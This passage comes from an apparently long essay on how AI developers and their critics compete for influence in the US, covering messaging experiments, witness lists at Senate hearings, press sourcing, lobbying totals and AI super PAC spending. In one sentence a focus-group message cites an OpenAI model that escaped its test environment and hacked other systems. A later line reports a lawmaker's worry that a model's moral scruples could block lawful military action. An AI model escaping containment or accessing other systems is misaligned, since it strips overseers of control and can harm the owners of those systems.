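She answers two claims and half of a third, leaves one unanswered, and never mentions her own study. If correcting a claim takes four times as long as making it, she can answer everything only if the executive speaks for no more than a fifth of their shared 210 seconds, or 42 seconds.

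The senator could change this by asking the executive, "What is your evidence for that?" It would take three seconds and put the burden of proof back on the person who made the claim. The professor could also answer only the most important claim and say that the others are just as weak, though the senator would have to take her word for it. She could send corrections in writing afterwards, but few people would read them.

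Critics can use the same tactic. An activist can say in five seconds that every chatbot question wastes a bottle of water, and the executive then needs a minute to explain how data centres are cooled and why estimates differ so widely. Brief claims help whichever side is less careful, especially when listeners expect an answer to every claim.

### What experiments find about warnings

Critics also have some advantages. Bad news may influence people more than good news, and a disaster makes a better story than a safe product. Nobody can prove that a disaster won't happen. If a senator asks an executive to guarantee that the next model will be safe, an honest executive has to say no, and even "very probably" sounds like admitting a risk.

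Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, ran an experiment with 2,142 Americans in which some read that AI saves energy and others read that it consumes a great deal. On a scale from −100 to 100, the good news raised people's view of AI's environmental impact by about 21 points, and the bad news lowered it by about 29. The bad news also made people more pessimistic about what AI would do for humanity in general, while the good news had no clear effect on that.

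The negative text's effect may have spread further because it was about AI in general, while the positive one was mostly about energy efficiency in buildings, so this may not show that negative information weighs more. The positive text also had larger effects on some measures, raising support for subsidies by 15 points, while the negative text lowered it by 6. It also increased interest in AI-enabled appliances, which the negative text didn't affect. Whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference.

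Warnings of catastrophe can also change people's minds quickly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard event about a book arguing that building superhuman AI would kill everyone. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among attendees who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The attendees had chosen to come and were already much more worried than the public, so the contrast between newcomers and experts is more informative than the overall rise.

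Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had 97 people read excerpts from three articles about severe AI risks. Afterwards, they had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make AI safe. The loss of confidence could make it harder for critics to argue for mandatory testing, but the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after, which may explain some of the drop. Another 718 people read neutral articles that described AI either in human terms, such as "how they think", or in mechanical ones. The wording made little or no difference to their views.

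Vivid warnings seem to be less persuasive than one might expect. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* reports an experiment in which describing AI as social progress produced more support for it than describing it as a Pandora's box, but adding pictures of menacing film robots had no effect. Extinction may also be a poor subject for a campaign. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans different sets of four messages and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about extinction did worst. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for advocacy and communications groups, suggest that people avoid thinking about death and find threats unconvincing when they are unconnected to their own lives. However, the survey measured which messages people preferred,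 and in the focus groups, people who worried about losing their jobs rarely saw this as a reason for political action.

Critics who focus on discrimination, misinformation and other present harms often fear that talk of extinction distracts the public from them. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or read no headlines. The headlines about existential risks made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third.

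Headlines about existential risk from AI did not consistently reduce concern about its present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and the larger third experiment found no such drop. Participants in every group thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. The experiments measured how a few headlines affected individuals, so they can't show whether discussing extinction in hearings takes time away from discrimination.

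Critics may not have to choose between immediate harms and catastrophic risk. In July and August 2026, the messaging firm Engagious had small groups of conservatives and liberals rate messages about AI risk as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one story in favour of safety rules worked with men and women on both sides. It began with jobs, children and data centres, moved on to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, and then turned to catastrophe. Such a story also gives an executive three kinds of claim to answer in the rest of the five minutes.

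## Who is heard in hearings, the press and live debates

A critic can tell a committee that story only if its chair invites her. Being invited is a separate advantage from being persuasive, and most of the evidence on hearings is about invitations.

Invitations can matter as much as skill, though. In the invented hearing, one executive and one professor left undecided senators 39% confident in the testing bill. If every witness were as persuasive as the professor, but the chair invited three executives and one professor, the same arithmetic would leave the senators at 31%. This calculation treats the three executives as separate pieces of evidence. A careful senator would give the second and third little weight if they only repeated the first, but the research on repeated statements suggests that many listeners aren't so careful.

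### Who testifies before Congress

The best evidence on who is invited to testify at congressional hearings predates the AI debate. Ban, Park and You (2022), in *How Are Politicians Informed*, collected the names and employers of 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 hearings between 1960 and 2018. Federal officials made up a quarter of the witnesses. Corporations, trade associations and farm groups supplied 17%, about twice the share from think tanks and universities (8%), and labour unions supplied 2%. Only about a fifth as many people testify now as in the late 1970s.

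Committee chairs have the final say on most invitations, but their party makes little difference to who is invited. In House hearings on legislation, the share of witnesses from trade associations was about 1.2 percentage points lower under Democratic majorities than under Republican ones, and the share from unions was 0.3 points higher. Divided government had larger effects. When the president belonged to the other party, the share of federal officials fell by 2.6 points, and the share of researchers rose by about 2 points from an average of 9.3%. The drop in officials was concentrated on subjects the president had stressed in State of the Union speeches. Ban and colleagues think committees want expert help but would rather not get it from the other party's administration.

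Who gets invited also depends on the purpose of the hearing. Committees that were exploring a subject without a bill invited more officials, researchers and corporations. Once they had a bill, they turned to trade associations, unions and membership groups, which can tell them who will object if it passes. AI companies and AI professors therefore tend to testify earlier than unions, while Congress is still deciding what the problem is.

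Ban and colleagues also tried to measure how analytical each group's testimony was by counting words such as "data", "cost" and "percent". Officials and researchers scored highest, and private citizens and religious groups lowest. The counts correlated reasonably well with human judgements (0.6), but they don't measure whether the analysis is sound. An executive who said a bill would cost $50 billion and reduce investment by 20 percent would score very well even if he had made up both numbers.

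The Office of Technology Assessment, created in 1972, gave Congress its own technical advice by writing reports for committees and helping them sort through competing experts. The new Republican majority in the House abolished it in 1995. Ban and colleagues studied the two House committees that had used it most, one covering energy and commerce and the other science and technology. They found that researchers' share of witnesses fell by at least 24% relative to other committees, instead of rising to replace the office's advice. Congress also cut committee staff at the same time, which left fewer people to prepare hearings and find good scientists, who are much harder to find than a corporation with a Washington office.

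Ban, Park and You (2025), in *How Congress Gathers Information*, say that legislators choose witnesses who "align with their legislative goals and political interests". This makes influence hard to detect. A senator who agrees with a witness at the end of a hearing may have been persuaded, or may have invited the witness because they already agreed.

### Six Senate hearings on AI

Leach's study of the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings in 2023 and 2024 is the closest look at how developers' ideas fared there. She writes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry". She counts 21 witnesses in one place but writes in another that industry made up "ten of sixteen". Her appendix lists and categorizes 21 people, and the industry's share depends on how one reads the categories.

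| Witnesses counted as industry | Number | Share of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Those listed only under the technology industry | 8 | 38% |
| Adding those listed under the industry and another field | 11 | 52% |
| Adding those listed as formerly in the industry | 13 | 62% |

The larger counts include several of the industry's best-known critics. Marcus, Bengio and Margaret Mitchell, who worked on AI ethics at Google, are in the 52%. Adding Toner and William Saunders, who had left OpenAI, raises the share to 62%. The eight people in the first row are also a mixed group. Five worked for OpenAI, IBM, Anthropic, Nvidia or Microsoft, and the other three ran start-ups that made or detected synthetic voices and video and appeared at a hearing on election deepfakes.

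Eight of the 21 witnesses have argued publicly for tighter limits on AI, while five came from large AI companies and their suppliers. Another three represented news publishers and broadcasters, who had their own dispute with the technology firms. Danielle Coffey, who heads a publishers' trade group, complained in written answers to senators' follow-up questions that Google had misused its monopoly power to take control of publishers' content (Coffey, 2024). Large AI companies had five of the nine seats at the first three hearings, which were the most famous. At the last one, in September 2024, all four witnesses were critics.

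Business was overrepresented at the six hearings, however one counts. It supplied just under a third of the non-government witnesses in Ban and colleagues' data, but 11 of 20 at these hearings if media executives count as business. Unions, membership groups and nonprofits together would normally have sent about four of the 21 witnesses. Only one witness, who advised a California initiative on technology and democracy, came close to representing such a group. Workers and consumers were therefore the groups most clearly missing.

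Leach sorted what the participants said into three themes. The first was that AI will bring enormous benefits. This theme includes Altman's hope that AI would one day help cure cancer, which Blumenthal later repeated without the caveat, and a speech by Senator Dick Durbin, who called AI's positive potential "enormous" and mentioned turning a sketch on a napkin into a working website. OpenAI had demonstrated something very similar two months earlier, so Durbin's example wasn't speculative.

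Leach's second theme was inevitability. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told the senators that the AI genie was already out of the bottle. Blumenthal said of the proposed pause in AI training, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush without law enforcement. Leach objects that this treats companies' decisions as events outside anyone's control, which gives legislators no reason to ask whether AI should be stopped.

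The third theme, which she calls AI nationalism, was that American companies promote American values and that strict regulation is foreign. Rijul Gupta, who ran one of the deepfake-detection start-ups, urged senators not to copy China's rules and contrasted them with America's market-driven tradition. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation" of particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

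Leach points out that executives described AI as unstoppable and also as so fragile that regulation might wreck it. The two claims are consistent if they mean that AI will arrive whatever America does but that American companies could lose their lead. Without that qualification, the claims are more useful to a company, because they make every restriction seem both futile and harmful.

The weak point is her account of who influenced whom. She describes senators taking up ideas that industry had laid out, but in several of her examples the senator spoke first. Senator Cory Booker said there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle" at the first hearing, in May 2023, and Dally used the image at the third, in September. Senator Chris Coons said at the first hearing that he was worried about Chinese AI reinforcing the Communist Party's values, almost a year before Gupta testified. Some executives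 had made related arguments by then, and the companies were talking to senators in private. But politicians were worrying about China and praising innovation long before OpenAI existed, and the executives may have been repeating the senators' ideas back to them.

A single researcher coded all of the testimony, looking for understandings of AI that served the industry, so there was no check on how often another reader would have picked the same passages. Leach gives examples of each theme without counting them. Someone looking for echoes of the critics would have found some too. Blumenthal said that "superhuman AI" might be only a couple of years away, which is the sort of thing worried researchers say. Four days before the third hearing, he and Hawley had published a framework that would require developers of the most powerful models to get a licence. That is hard to reconcile with Leach's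 claim that Blumenthal was unwilling to consider rules that would limit the companies' power.

Leach cites a longer record from another field. The legal scholar Ari Waldman studied more than fifteen hearings on privacy that the Senate Commerce Committee held between 2015 and 2020. At every one, technology executives defined privacy as a matter of users' choices about their own data, a definition that leaves the business of collecting data mostly alone. Waldman also found that federal regulators' reports often adopted the companies' own practices as a standard. This is more convincing than six hearings because it shows the same message over many years and then something resembling it in official documents, though the regulators might have chosen that approach anyway.

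### Schumer's forum and the hearings since

The day after the third hearing, Schumer held the closed meeting where every guest agreed that the government should have a role in regulating AI. The guests included Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, but also the president of the AFL-CIO, America's largest union federation, and Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who studies how to audit AI systems. More than sixty senators attended, but they could not question the guests directly, and reporters could not watch. Hawley complained that Congress was inviting the biggest monopolists in the world to give it tips and then shutting the public out.

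The format of Schumer's first forum probably suited the executives better than a hearing would have, because nobody could ask them a hostile follow-up question in front of cameras. Their fame also accounts for much of the attendance. But they could not perform for the public, and critics had the same access to the senators. The show of hands is weak evidence of persuasion, because it would have been awkward to be the only person in a room full of senators who thought the government had no role. Schumer held eight more forums that autumn and invited more than 150 people across the nine.

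Since then, the witness list has depended heavily on who chaired the hearing. In May 2025 Cruz, who opposes heavy regulation, held the Commerce Committee hearing at which Altman called prior approval "disastrous", and all four witnesses came from technology companies. Four months later Hawley, also a Republican, chaired a Judiciary subcommittee hearing on the harms of chatbots. Three parents testified about what had happened to their children after long conversations with AI companions, and two of them had lost sons to suicide. The other witnesses came from a children's advocacy group and a psychologists' association, and no AI company testified.

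Other hearings follow the same pattern. Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* reports that industry voices dominated another of the committee's panels and that the Democrats had little leverage. At a 2025 House hearing on what an AI framework should look like, witnesses warned that overreach could chill innovation and cited European law as the example to avoid. The subcommittee's chair, Representative Scott Fitzgerald, already largely agreed with them. The National Law Review quotes him recommending a "light-touch regulatory approach".

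Critics get to testify at hearings run by their opponents. At a House hearing on whether to override state AI laws, covered by StateScoop, one speaker argued that law "creates and enables innovation by stabilizing the marketplace" and that state regulation had helped make America a leader in digital technology. In September 2025, according to Akin's *AI Hearings* (2025), Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution told another House panel that Singapore's scheme for testing AI in finance protected consumers better than current American proposals, which would give companies more leeway. Both were answering the claim that regulation and innovation conflict, which had framed the hearings before they spoke.

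Legislators also bring their own concerns to these events. In April 2026 a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power" with AI executives, academics and companies that use AI, and members spent much of their time on what could go wrong. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Representative John McGuire, a Republican, was concerned that a model with moral scruples might stop American forces from taking lethal action. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, raised the use of AI in the war with Iran and the technology's energy consumption. Another Republican, William Timmons, asked whether it should be illegal to put someone's likeness into AI-generated pornography, according to an account posted by the Office of Rep. Min.

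### Whom reporters quote

Most voters never watch a hearing, and hear from developers and critics through the press. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, an early Oxford study of the subject, covers eight months of reporting in six British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, announcements and initiatives. Industry supplied a third of the sources, almost twice as many as universities and six times as many as government. One article in eight mentioned Elon Musk.

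That was in 2018, four years before ChatGPT, when a typical AI story might have been about a new running shoe. The Reuters Institute's follow-up, *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts*, looked at the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States, and found that a very small number of them got most of the news mentions.

The imbalance persisted in 2024. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, examined the New York Times' AI coverage from January to March of that year. Of the people quoted, 67% worked in the commercial technology industry. Civil society organisations accounted for 3.5% of the people mentioned. Barakat also noticed that the newspaper tended to call people inside the industry "experts", and in one article it called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". It usually cast academics and advocates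 as sceptics, and sometimes left out their names. Readers may come away thinking that the people who build AI are the ones who understand it, even if they don't notice these patterns.

The 67% and Oxford figures don't show that the industry's share has doubled, because the two studies cover different countries and different kinds of newspaper, and count differently. Barakat works for a firm that campaigns on the politics of technology, and her sample included stories in which a reporter could hardly avoid the company, such as the dismissal of a lawsuit brought by Musk's company X. Quoting someone also doesn't mean endorsing them, since an article about an executive's broken promise has to quote the promise.

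Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype*, found that coverage in three prominent American dailies was generally cautious and focused more on current uses of AI than on speculation about the future. Coverage was more positive when only developers or vendors were discussing their own tools. Relying on the company's account may make a story more positive. It could also be that reporters consult only the company for routine product launches, which would have received positive coverage anyway.

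The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports a similar finding for newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil between June 2020 and September 2023. The newspapers were fascinated by ChatGPT but more critical than earlier accounts of press hype had suggested. Lee and Park (2026), in *Framing Generative AI*, found that the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal wrote most often about generative AI's effects on society and the economy, and placed responsibility for its ethical problems on society more often than on individuals. Developers might welcome that framing because it doesn't hold any particular company responsible.

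The newest of these studies, *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), compares regions of the world and finds that North American news about AI is disproportionately cautionary. The difference shrinks considerably after adjusting for how negative North American journalism is in general, so critics are not responsible for all of the cautionary coverage. By contrast, *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a study that found almost no stories about AI's risks in Chinese state-aligned media.

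Together, the studies suggest that developers are quoted much more than critics, but that the stories quoting them have become fairly sceptical. Access to reporters makes a company more familiar and lets it state its case, without giving it control over how the story is presented.

### The Munk Debate

A formal debate seems like a cleaner test of persuasion, because both sides get the same time and the audience votes before and after. The best-known debate on AI risk was the Munk Debate held in Toronto on 22 June 2023, on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who helped organise the call for a pause, argued for the motion. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it.

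The share of the audience that agreed with the motion fell from 67% before the debate to 64% afterwards. LeCun and Mitchell, who argued against it, won under the usual rule that the side that gains votes wins. People who doubt the risk have cited this as a victory on the merits, and people who worry about it have cited it as a sign that their side debates badly.

A three-point shift can't support either conclusion. The sceptics had 67% of the room left to convert, while their opponents had only 33%. If one in eleven members of each camp had changed their minds, about six points would have moved from agreement to disagreement and three the other way, leaving 64% in agreement. The actual result is therefore what one would expect if both pairs were equally persuasive.

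The audience's opinion may not have really shifted. Some people leave early or skip the second vote, and if a thousand people voted each time but weren't all the same people, chance alone would often produce a three-point gap. A net change of three points could also mean that almost nobody changed their mind or that a third of the room did. The second vote was taken minutes after the closing statements, among people who had bought tickets to hear an argument about AI.

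Even a thirty-point shift would have been weak evidence about developers and critics, because three of the four speakers were critics in one sense or another, and they were on both sides of the motion. LeCun worked for a developer. Mitchell is an academic who has spent years criticising exaggerated claims about AI, including the industry's, and she argued that talk of extinction was speculative and drew attention from harms already happening. The other two speakers were professors who wanted tighter limits on AI.

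Audiences can also move the other way, as the one at the Harvard book event did after hearing the case for alarm. On both evenings, the format and the choice of speaker may have mattered more than any general advantage one side has.

### What the public wants

Whatever happens in hearings, AI companies have not persuaded the public that they should regulate themselves. In a spring 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% preferred to go as fast as possible with fewer rules. Large majorities of both parties chose the slower option.

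The Pew Research Center published a comparison of public and expert opinion the same year that asked the question the other way round. Among American adults, 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% that it would go too far. Of the experts, people who work on AI or study it, 56% thought the technology would have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. But 56% of the experts also worried that regulation would not go far enough, so knowing more about AI seems to go with more optimism but not with less support for regulation.

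These poll numbers have limits. It is easy to agree that safety matters, and fewer respondents would support the rules if the pollster mentioned China or the cost of compliance. Many people who want these rules also don't trust the government to write good ones.

Hostility to the industry also depends on the question people are asked. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that pessimists about generative AI's effect on society outnumbered optimists in three countries, including the United States. But the media researcher Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, writing about which sectors' use of generative AI people trust, notes that AI companies attract more optimism than pessimism. Politicians fared worst, with pessimists outnumbering optimists by 25 percentage points. People can think a company's chatbot will be useful to them and still dislike the effect they expect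 it to have on others.

### Winning the room and losing the public

Most people want AI developers regulated, which would be odd if developers were very persuasive. Part of the explanation is that nobody has shown that developers win over their audiences. The evidence that they do consists of friendly witness lists, a show of hands and some senators' remarks, and in most of these cases the audience already agreed with them or leaned their way. No one surveys senators before and after a hearing, and the one debate with a recorded vote came out about even.

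Developers have also been making some of the critics' case for them. Altman told the senators at the first hearing that his worst fear was that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world". The more persuasive an executive is on this point, the more worried the public gets, and ordinary listeners who believe him have good reason to want limits on his company. The senators also heard a proposal for how to write those limits, and might have come away thinking that OpenAI was the responsible company in the industry.

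Members of Congress and voters also have different concerns about AI. Members of Congress often think about competition with China, investment in their states and the wording of a particular clause, and a company has something specific to offer on all of these. Most voters think about their jobs, electricity bills and children, and they don't need an expert to tell them how they feel about those. Reassurance in the press has to compete with what they see at home and at work.

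Finally, the industry depends less on public support than its critics do. Existing law stands when a bill stalls, so a company that opposes a bill only has to create doubt among a few committee members. Its critics have to get a majority with vague views to press those same members for months about a clause that hardly anyone has read. Even a bill with 80% public support can fail if its supporters never call their senators and a company's policy team calls every week.

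## Money, staff and elections

A company with enough money can employ a policy team to call a senator's office every week and repeat the company's account of a bill until it sounds familiar. In the experiments on repetition, familiarity was enough to make a claim seem truer. The team can also draft an amendment overnight, commission a study for a witness to cite, and buy advertisements in the senator's home state. Critics do the same things when they have the money.

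Much of this spending isn't meant to change anyone's mind, but it can still change laws. Money therefore matters in ways that the argument about persuasion doesn't cover.

### Free help for allies

Lobbyists spend much of their time on legislators who already agree with them, which would be an odd way to persuade people or buy votes. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that they do it to help these allies get further with things they already want to do. Members of Congress care about more subjects than their staff have time for, so lobbyists give friendly members information, political intelligence and labour. Hall and Deardorff compare this help to a matching grant.

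A company can get more work done on a bill by matching a legislative office's hours than by donating the same number of hours outright. Suppose a friendly senator's staff have 100 hours a month for legislation and spend 20 of them on an AI bill. A company offers an hour of its experts' time for every hour the staff put in. Under a standard economic assumption about how people divide a budget (Cobb-Douglas preferences), the staff still spend 20 hours, so the bill gets 40 in total. If the company instead gave them 20 hours of finished work, the staff would move 16 of their own hours to other causes, and the bill would get only 24. In both cases the company gives 20 hours and the senator's opinion of the bill stays the same.

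On this theory, developers' money does most for members who already favour light regulation and does little to persuade an opponent like Hawley. Members who share the critics' worries get similar help only if critics can pay for it. If the two sides swapped budgets, Congress could pass different bills without any senator changing their beliefs.

Other research finds that lobbyists also approach undecided members, so lobbying probably involves some persuasion. Federal lobbying reports can't show how much, because they name the chambers and agencies that a company contacted but not the individual members, who could be allies, opponents or undecided. In the second quarter of 2026, for example, Anthropic's lobbyists met lawmakers in both chambers and officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy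 fights* (2026).

### Whether the richer side wins

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues randomly selected 98 issues that lobbyists were working on and followed them for four years. Sixty percent of the campaigns failed to change policy. Resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful campaigns.

That is a weak relationship, but it could still matter. If "explained" has its usual statistical meaning, 5% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. If all the competing sides were split into a richer half and a poorer half, and half of all sides won, that correlation would mean the richer half won 61% of the time and the poorer half 39%. The true gap should be smaller, since 5% is an upper limit, but a company with billions at stake would pay for a few extra percentage points.

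The link between money and policy outcomes is weak partly because rich and poor groups often end up on the same side, so the sides are more evenly matched than the groups within them. In AI, for example, Anthropic and teachers' unions have both funded groups that want stronger rules. Existing policy is also hard to change, whoever is paying. Baumgartner and colleagues find that when policy does change, the change tends to be large.

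The study began with issues that already had lobbyists, so it couldn't measure how money affects which issues get any attention. A review published by the Cato Institute reports the researchers' view that money doesn't bring victory but does ensure a group can take part, and that the concerns of the poor are missing from Congress's agenda. People whom a hiring tool unfairly rejected are in a similar position, because they don't know it happened and so can't hire a lobbyist.

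### What the companies spend

Eleven large technology, social media and AI companies spent a combined $20 million on federal lobbying between January and March 2026, according to *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) by Issue One, a group that campaigns to reduce the role of money in politics. Munis (2026), in *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress*, reports that six of the companies (Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI) together had 307 lobbyists, more than one for every two members of Congress. Alphabet had 88 and Meta 86.

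The table shows spending by quarter. The first-quarter figures come from Munis and from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and most of the second-quarter figures come from Axios' later article. The comparison with Nvidia comes from Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). The third-quarter figures come from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) and from *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group.

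| Company | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million | $5.9 million |
| Google | $2.9 million | $3.57 million | – |
| Anthropic | $1.56 million | nearly $2 million | about $7.5 million with OpenAI and Nvidia |
| OpenAI | $1.02 million | $1.2 million | (see Anthropic) |
| Nvidia | – | less than Anthropic | (see Anthropic) |

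Google's parent company, Alphabet, reports through several subsidiaries, which together spent $4.13 million in the first quarter. POGO's third-quarter total isn't comparable with the earlier columns. POGO calls it a 23% increase, which implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, but the table's second-quarter figures add up to at most $5.2 million.

Anthropic and OpenAI build some of the most powerful models, but both spend much less than Meta on lobbying. They are catching up quickly. Anthropic spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and more than four times as much in the same quarter a year later.

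A lobbying report lists topics but not the amount spent on each, so nobody can work out how much of Meta's $5.9 million was spent on lobbying about AI. In the first half of 2026 Meta also lobbied on children's online safety, privacy, encryption and copyright, and Microsoft lobbied on tax, digital trade and software patents. Some of Anthropic's lobbying was about its own troubles with the government. It was in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models, and in June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led the company to take models offline.

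Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Microsoft, Meta and Google led the spending, but some of the money presumably came from companies that use AI but don't develop it, since anyone with an interest in AI can hire a lobbyist.

Some of the money also goes to arguing for regulation. Munis describes two rival bills in Illinois this spring. OpenAI supported one that would shield developers of the most advanced models from liability if they caused 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic supported another that would make developers publish safety plans and would create a system for reporting dangerous incidents. The two companies' combined budgets would be a misleading measure of the industry's influence, because the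 companies sometimes support opposing sides.

### Money on the critics' side

AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the 2026 campaigns by mid-October, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO in October 2026 that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". That was roughly true a few years ago but is now wrong, at least for elections.

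Some of the donors work in the industry. Curi mentions researchers at OpenAI and at Redwood, an AI safety research group. Curi also mentions Guardrails Alliance, which is backed by technology workers and had raised $11.7 million. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, gave money because he feared a repeat of 2024, when, in his view, crypto companies' spending had shaped most candidates' positions.

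Safety groups have also had philanthropic support for years, notably from Coefficient Giving, the foundation that Dustin Moskovitz finances. Curi notes that the foundation has close ties to executives at AI companies, especially Anthropic. In October 2023 Politico reported that the foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays for fellows to work on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Industry allies say this gives a small movement outsized influence over policy.

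Fellowships are an unusually direct legislative subsidy, since they give the member a full-time expert at no cost. A fellow may matter more than several lobbyists because the fellow works inside the office and helps decide which lobbyists' memos the member reads. But the office chooses the fellow and assigns the work, so a member with no interest in AI risk is unlikely to take one on to work on it. Developers have also funded fellows. Politico reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

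The two sides' total budgets are hard to compare. Philanthropic grants to safety groups pay for a lot of technical research, and American charities can do only limited lobbying. Companies' lobbying totals leave out public relations and most of their chief executives' time. Developers almost certainly spend more on ordinary lobbying, but critics who worry about catastrophe have enough money to hire experts and place staff.

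Critics who focus on discrimination and surveillance are in a much weaker position. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) sorts the people arguing about AI policy into six groups and finds that the "AI Ethics" group has influence but no political spending. So the funding gap among critics may be larger than the gap between Anthropic's allies and OpenAI's.

### Two networks of super PACs

A super PAC is a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The two largest super PAC networks in the AI debate treated the 2026 midterms as a test of their political influence.

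Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The group wants light regulation and one national set of AI rules that would override state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) summarises the industry's argument that 50 different sets of rules would slow development and help China.

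Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, launched a few months later to oppose it. According to Gage, Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit associated with the network. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million. So the contest was partly between two groups of developers.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) says that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups ahead of the midterms, and presents this as an attempt to buy influence over regulation. The total includes money from Anthropic. If it includes all of Anthropic's $40 million, more than a fifth of the total went to a group that wants stricter rules than the Leading the Future network does. The Campaign Legal Center's concern about a few very rich donors applies to both networks, but the donors don't all want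 the same regulation.

Anthropic stipulated that Public First Action couldn't spend the money on elections. The restriction may have little effect, because a group that receives money for policy education can move its other money from education to elections, just as the senator's office moved 16 hours to other causes.

The networks' advertising often had little to do with AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, for having "fought back against MAGA", while another called Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior". Ads like these can help elect someone who will be grateful to the network, or frighten someone who might otherwise sponsor a bill, but they can't persuade voters that AI is safe or dangerous.

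### The Alex Bores race

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of federal campaign records for The Intercept. They spent $21.3 million of this (42%) supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores was a New York state assembly member running in the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. He was a co-author of the RAISE Act, the state's law on the safety of advanced AI.

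Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him. These figures add up to slightly more than Sledge's total, so the exact split is uncertain, but Bores's supporters seem to have spent nearly twice as much as his opponents.

Bores came second, and each camp can find some comfort in the result. The industry spent $8.1 million on the race, and Leading the Future got the defeat it wanted. But the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety and supports AI rules, though he might be less effective on the subject than Bores, who has already written an AI law.

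It's not clear that either side's money affected the result. The attacks may have cost Bores votes, or made him famous as the man AI investors feared. If they did both, and Public First's money roughly offset the remaining effect, he might have finished second without any of the spending. Sledge suggests that the race pushed the industry to take a less public role as anger over data centres and jobs grew.

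Spending in primaries makes sense for a group that wants to change votes. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising have about zero effect on average on whom people vote for in general elections. They found signs of larger effects in primaries, where voters can't simply vote for their party. Most of the experiments tested methods such as door-to-door visits, phone calls and mail, so they provide less evidence about online video.

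### The general election

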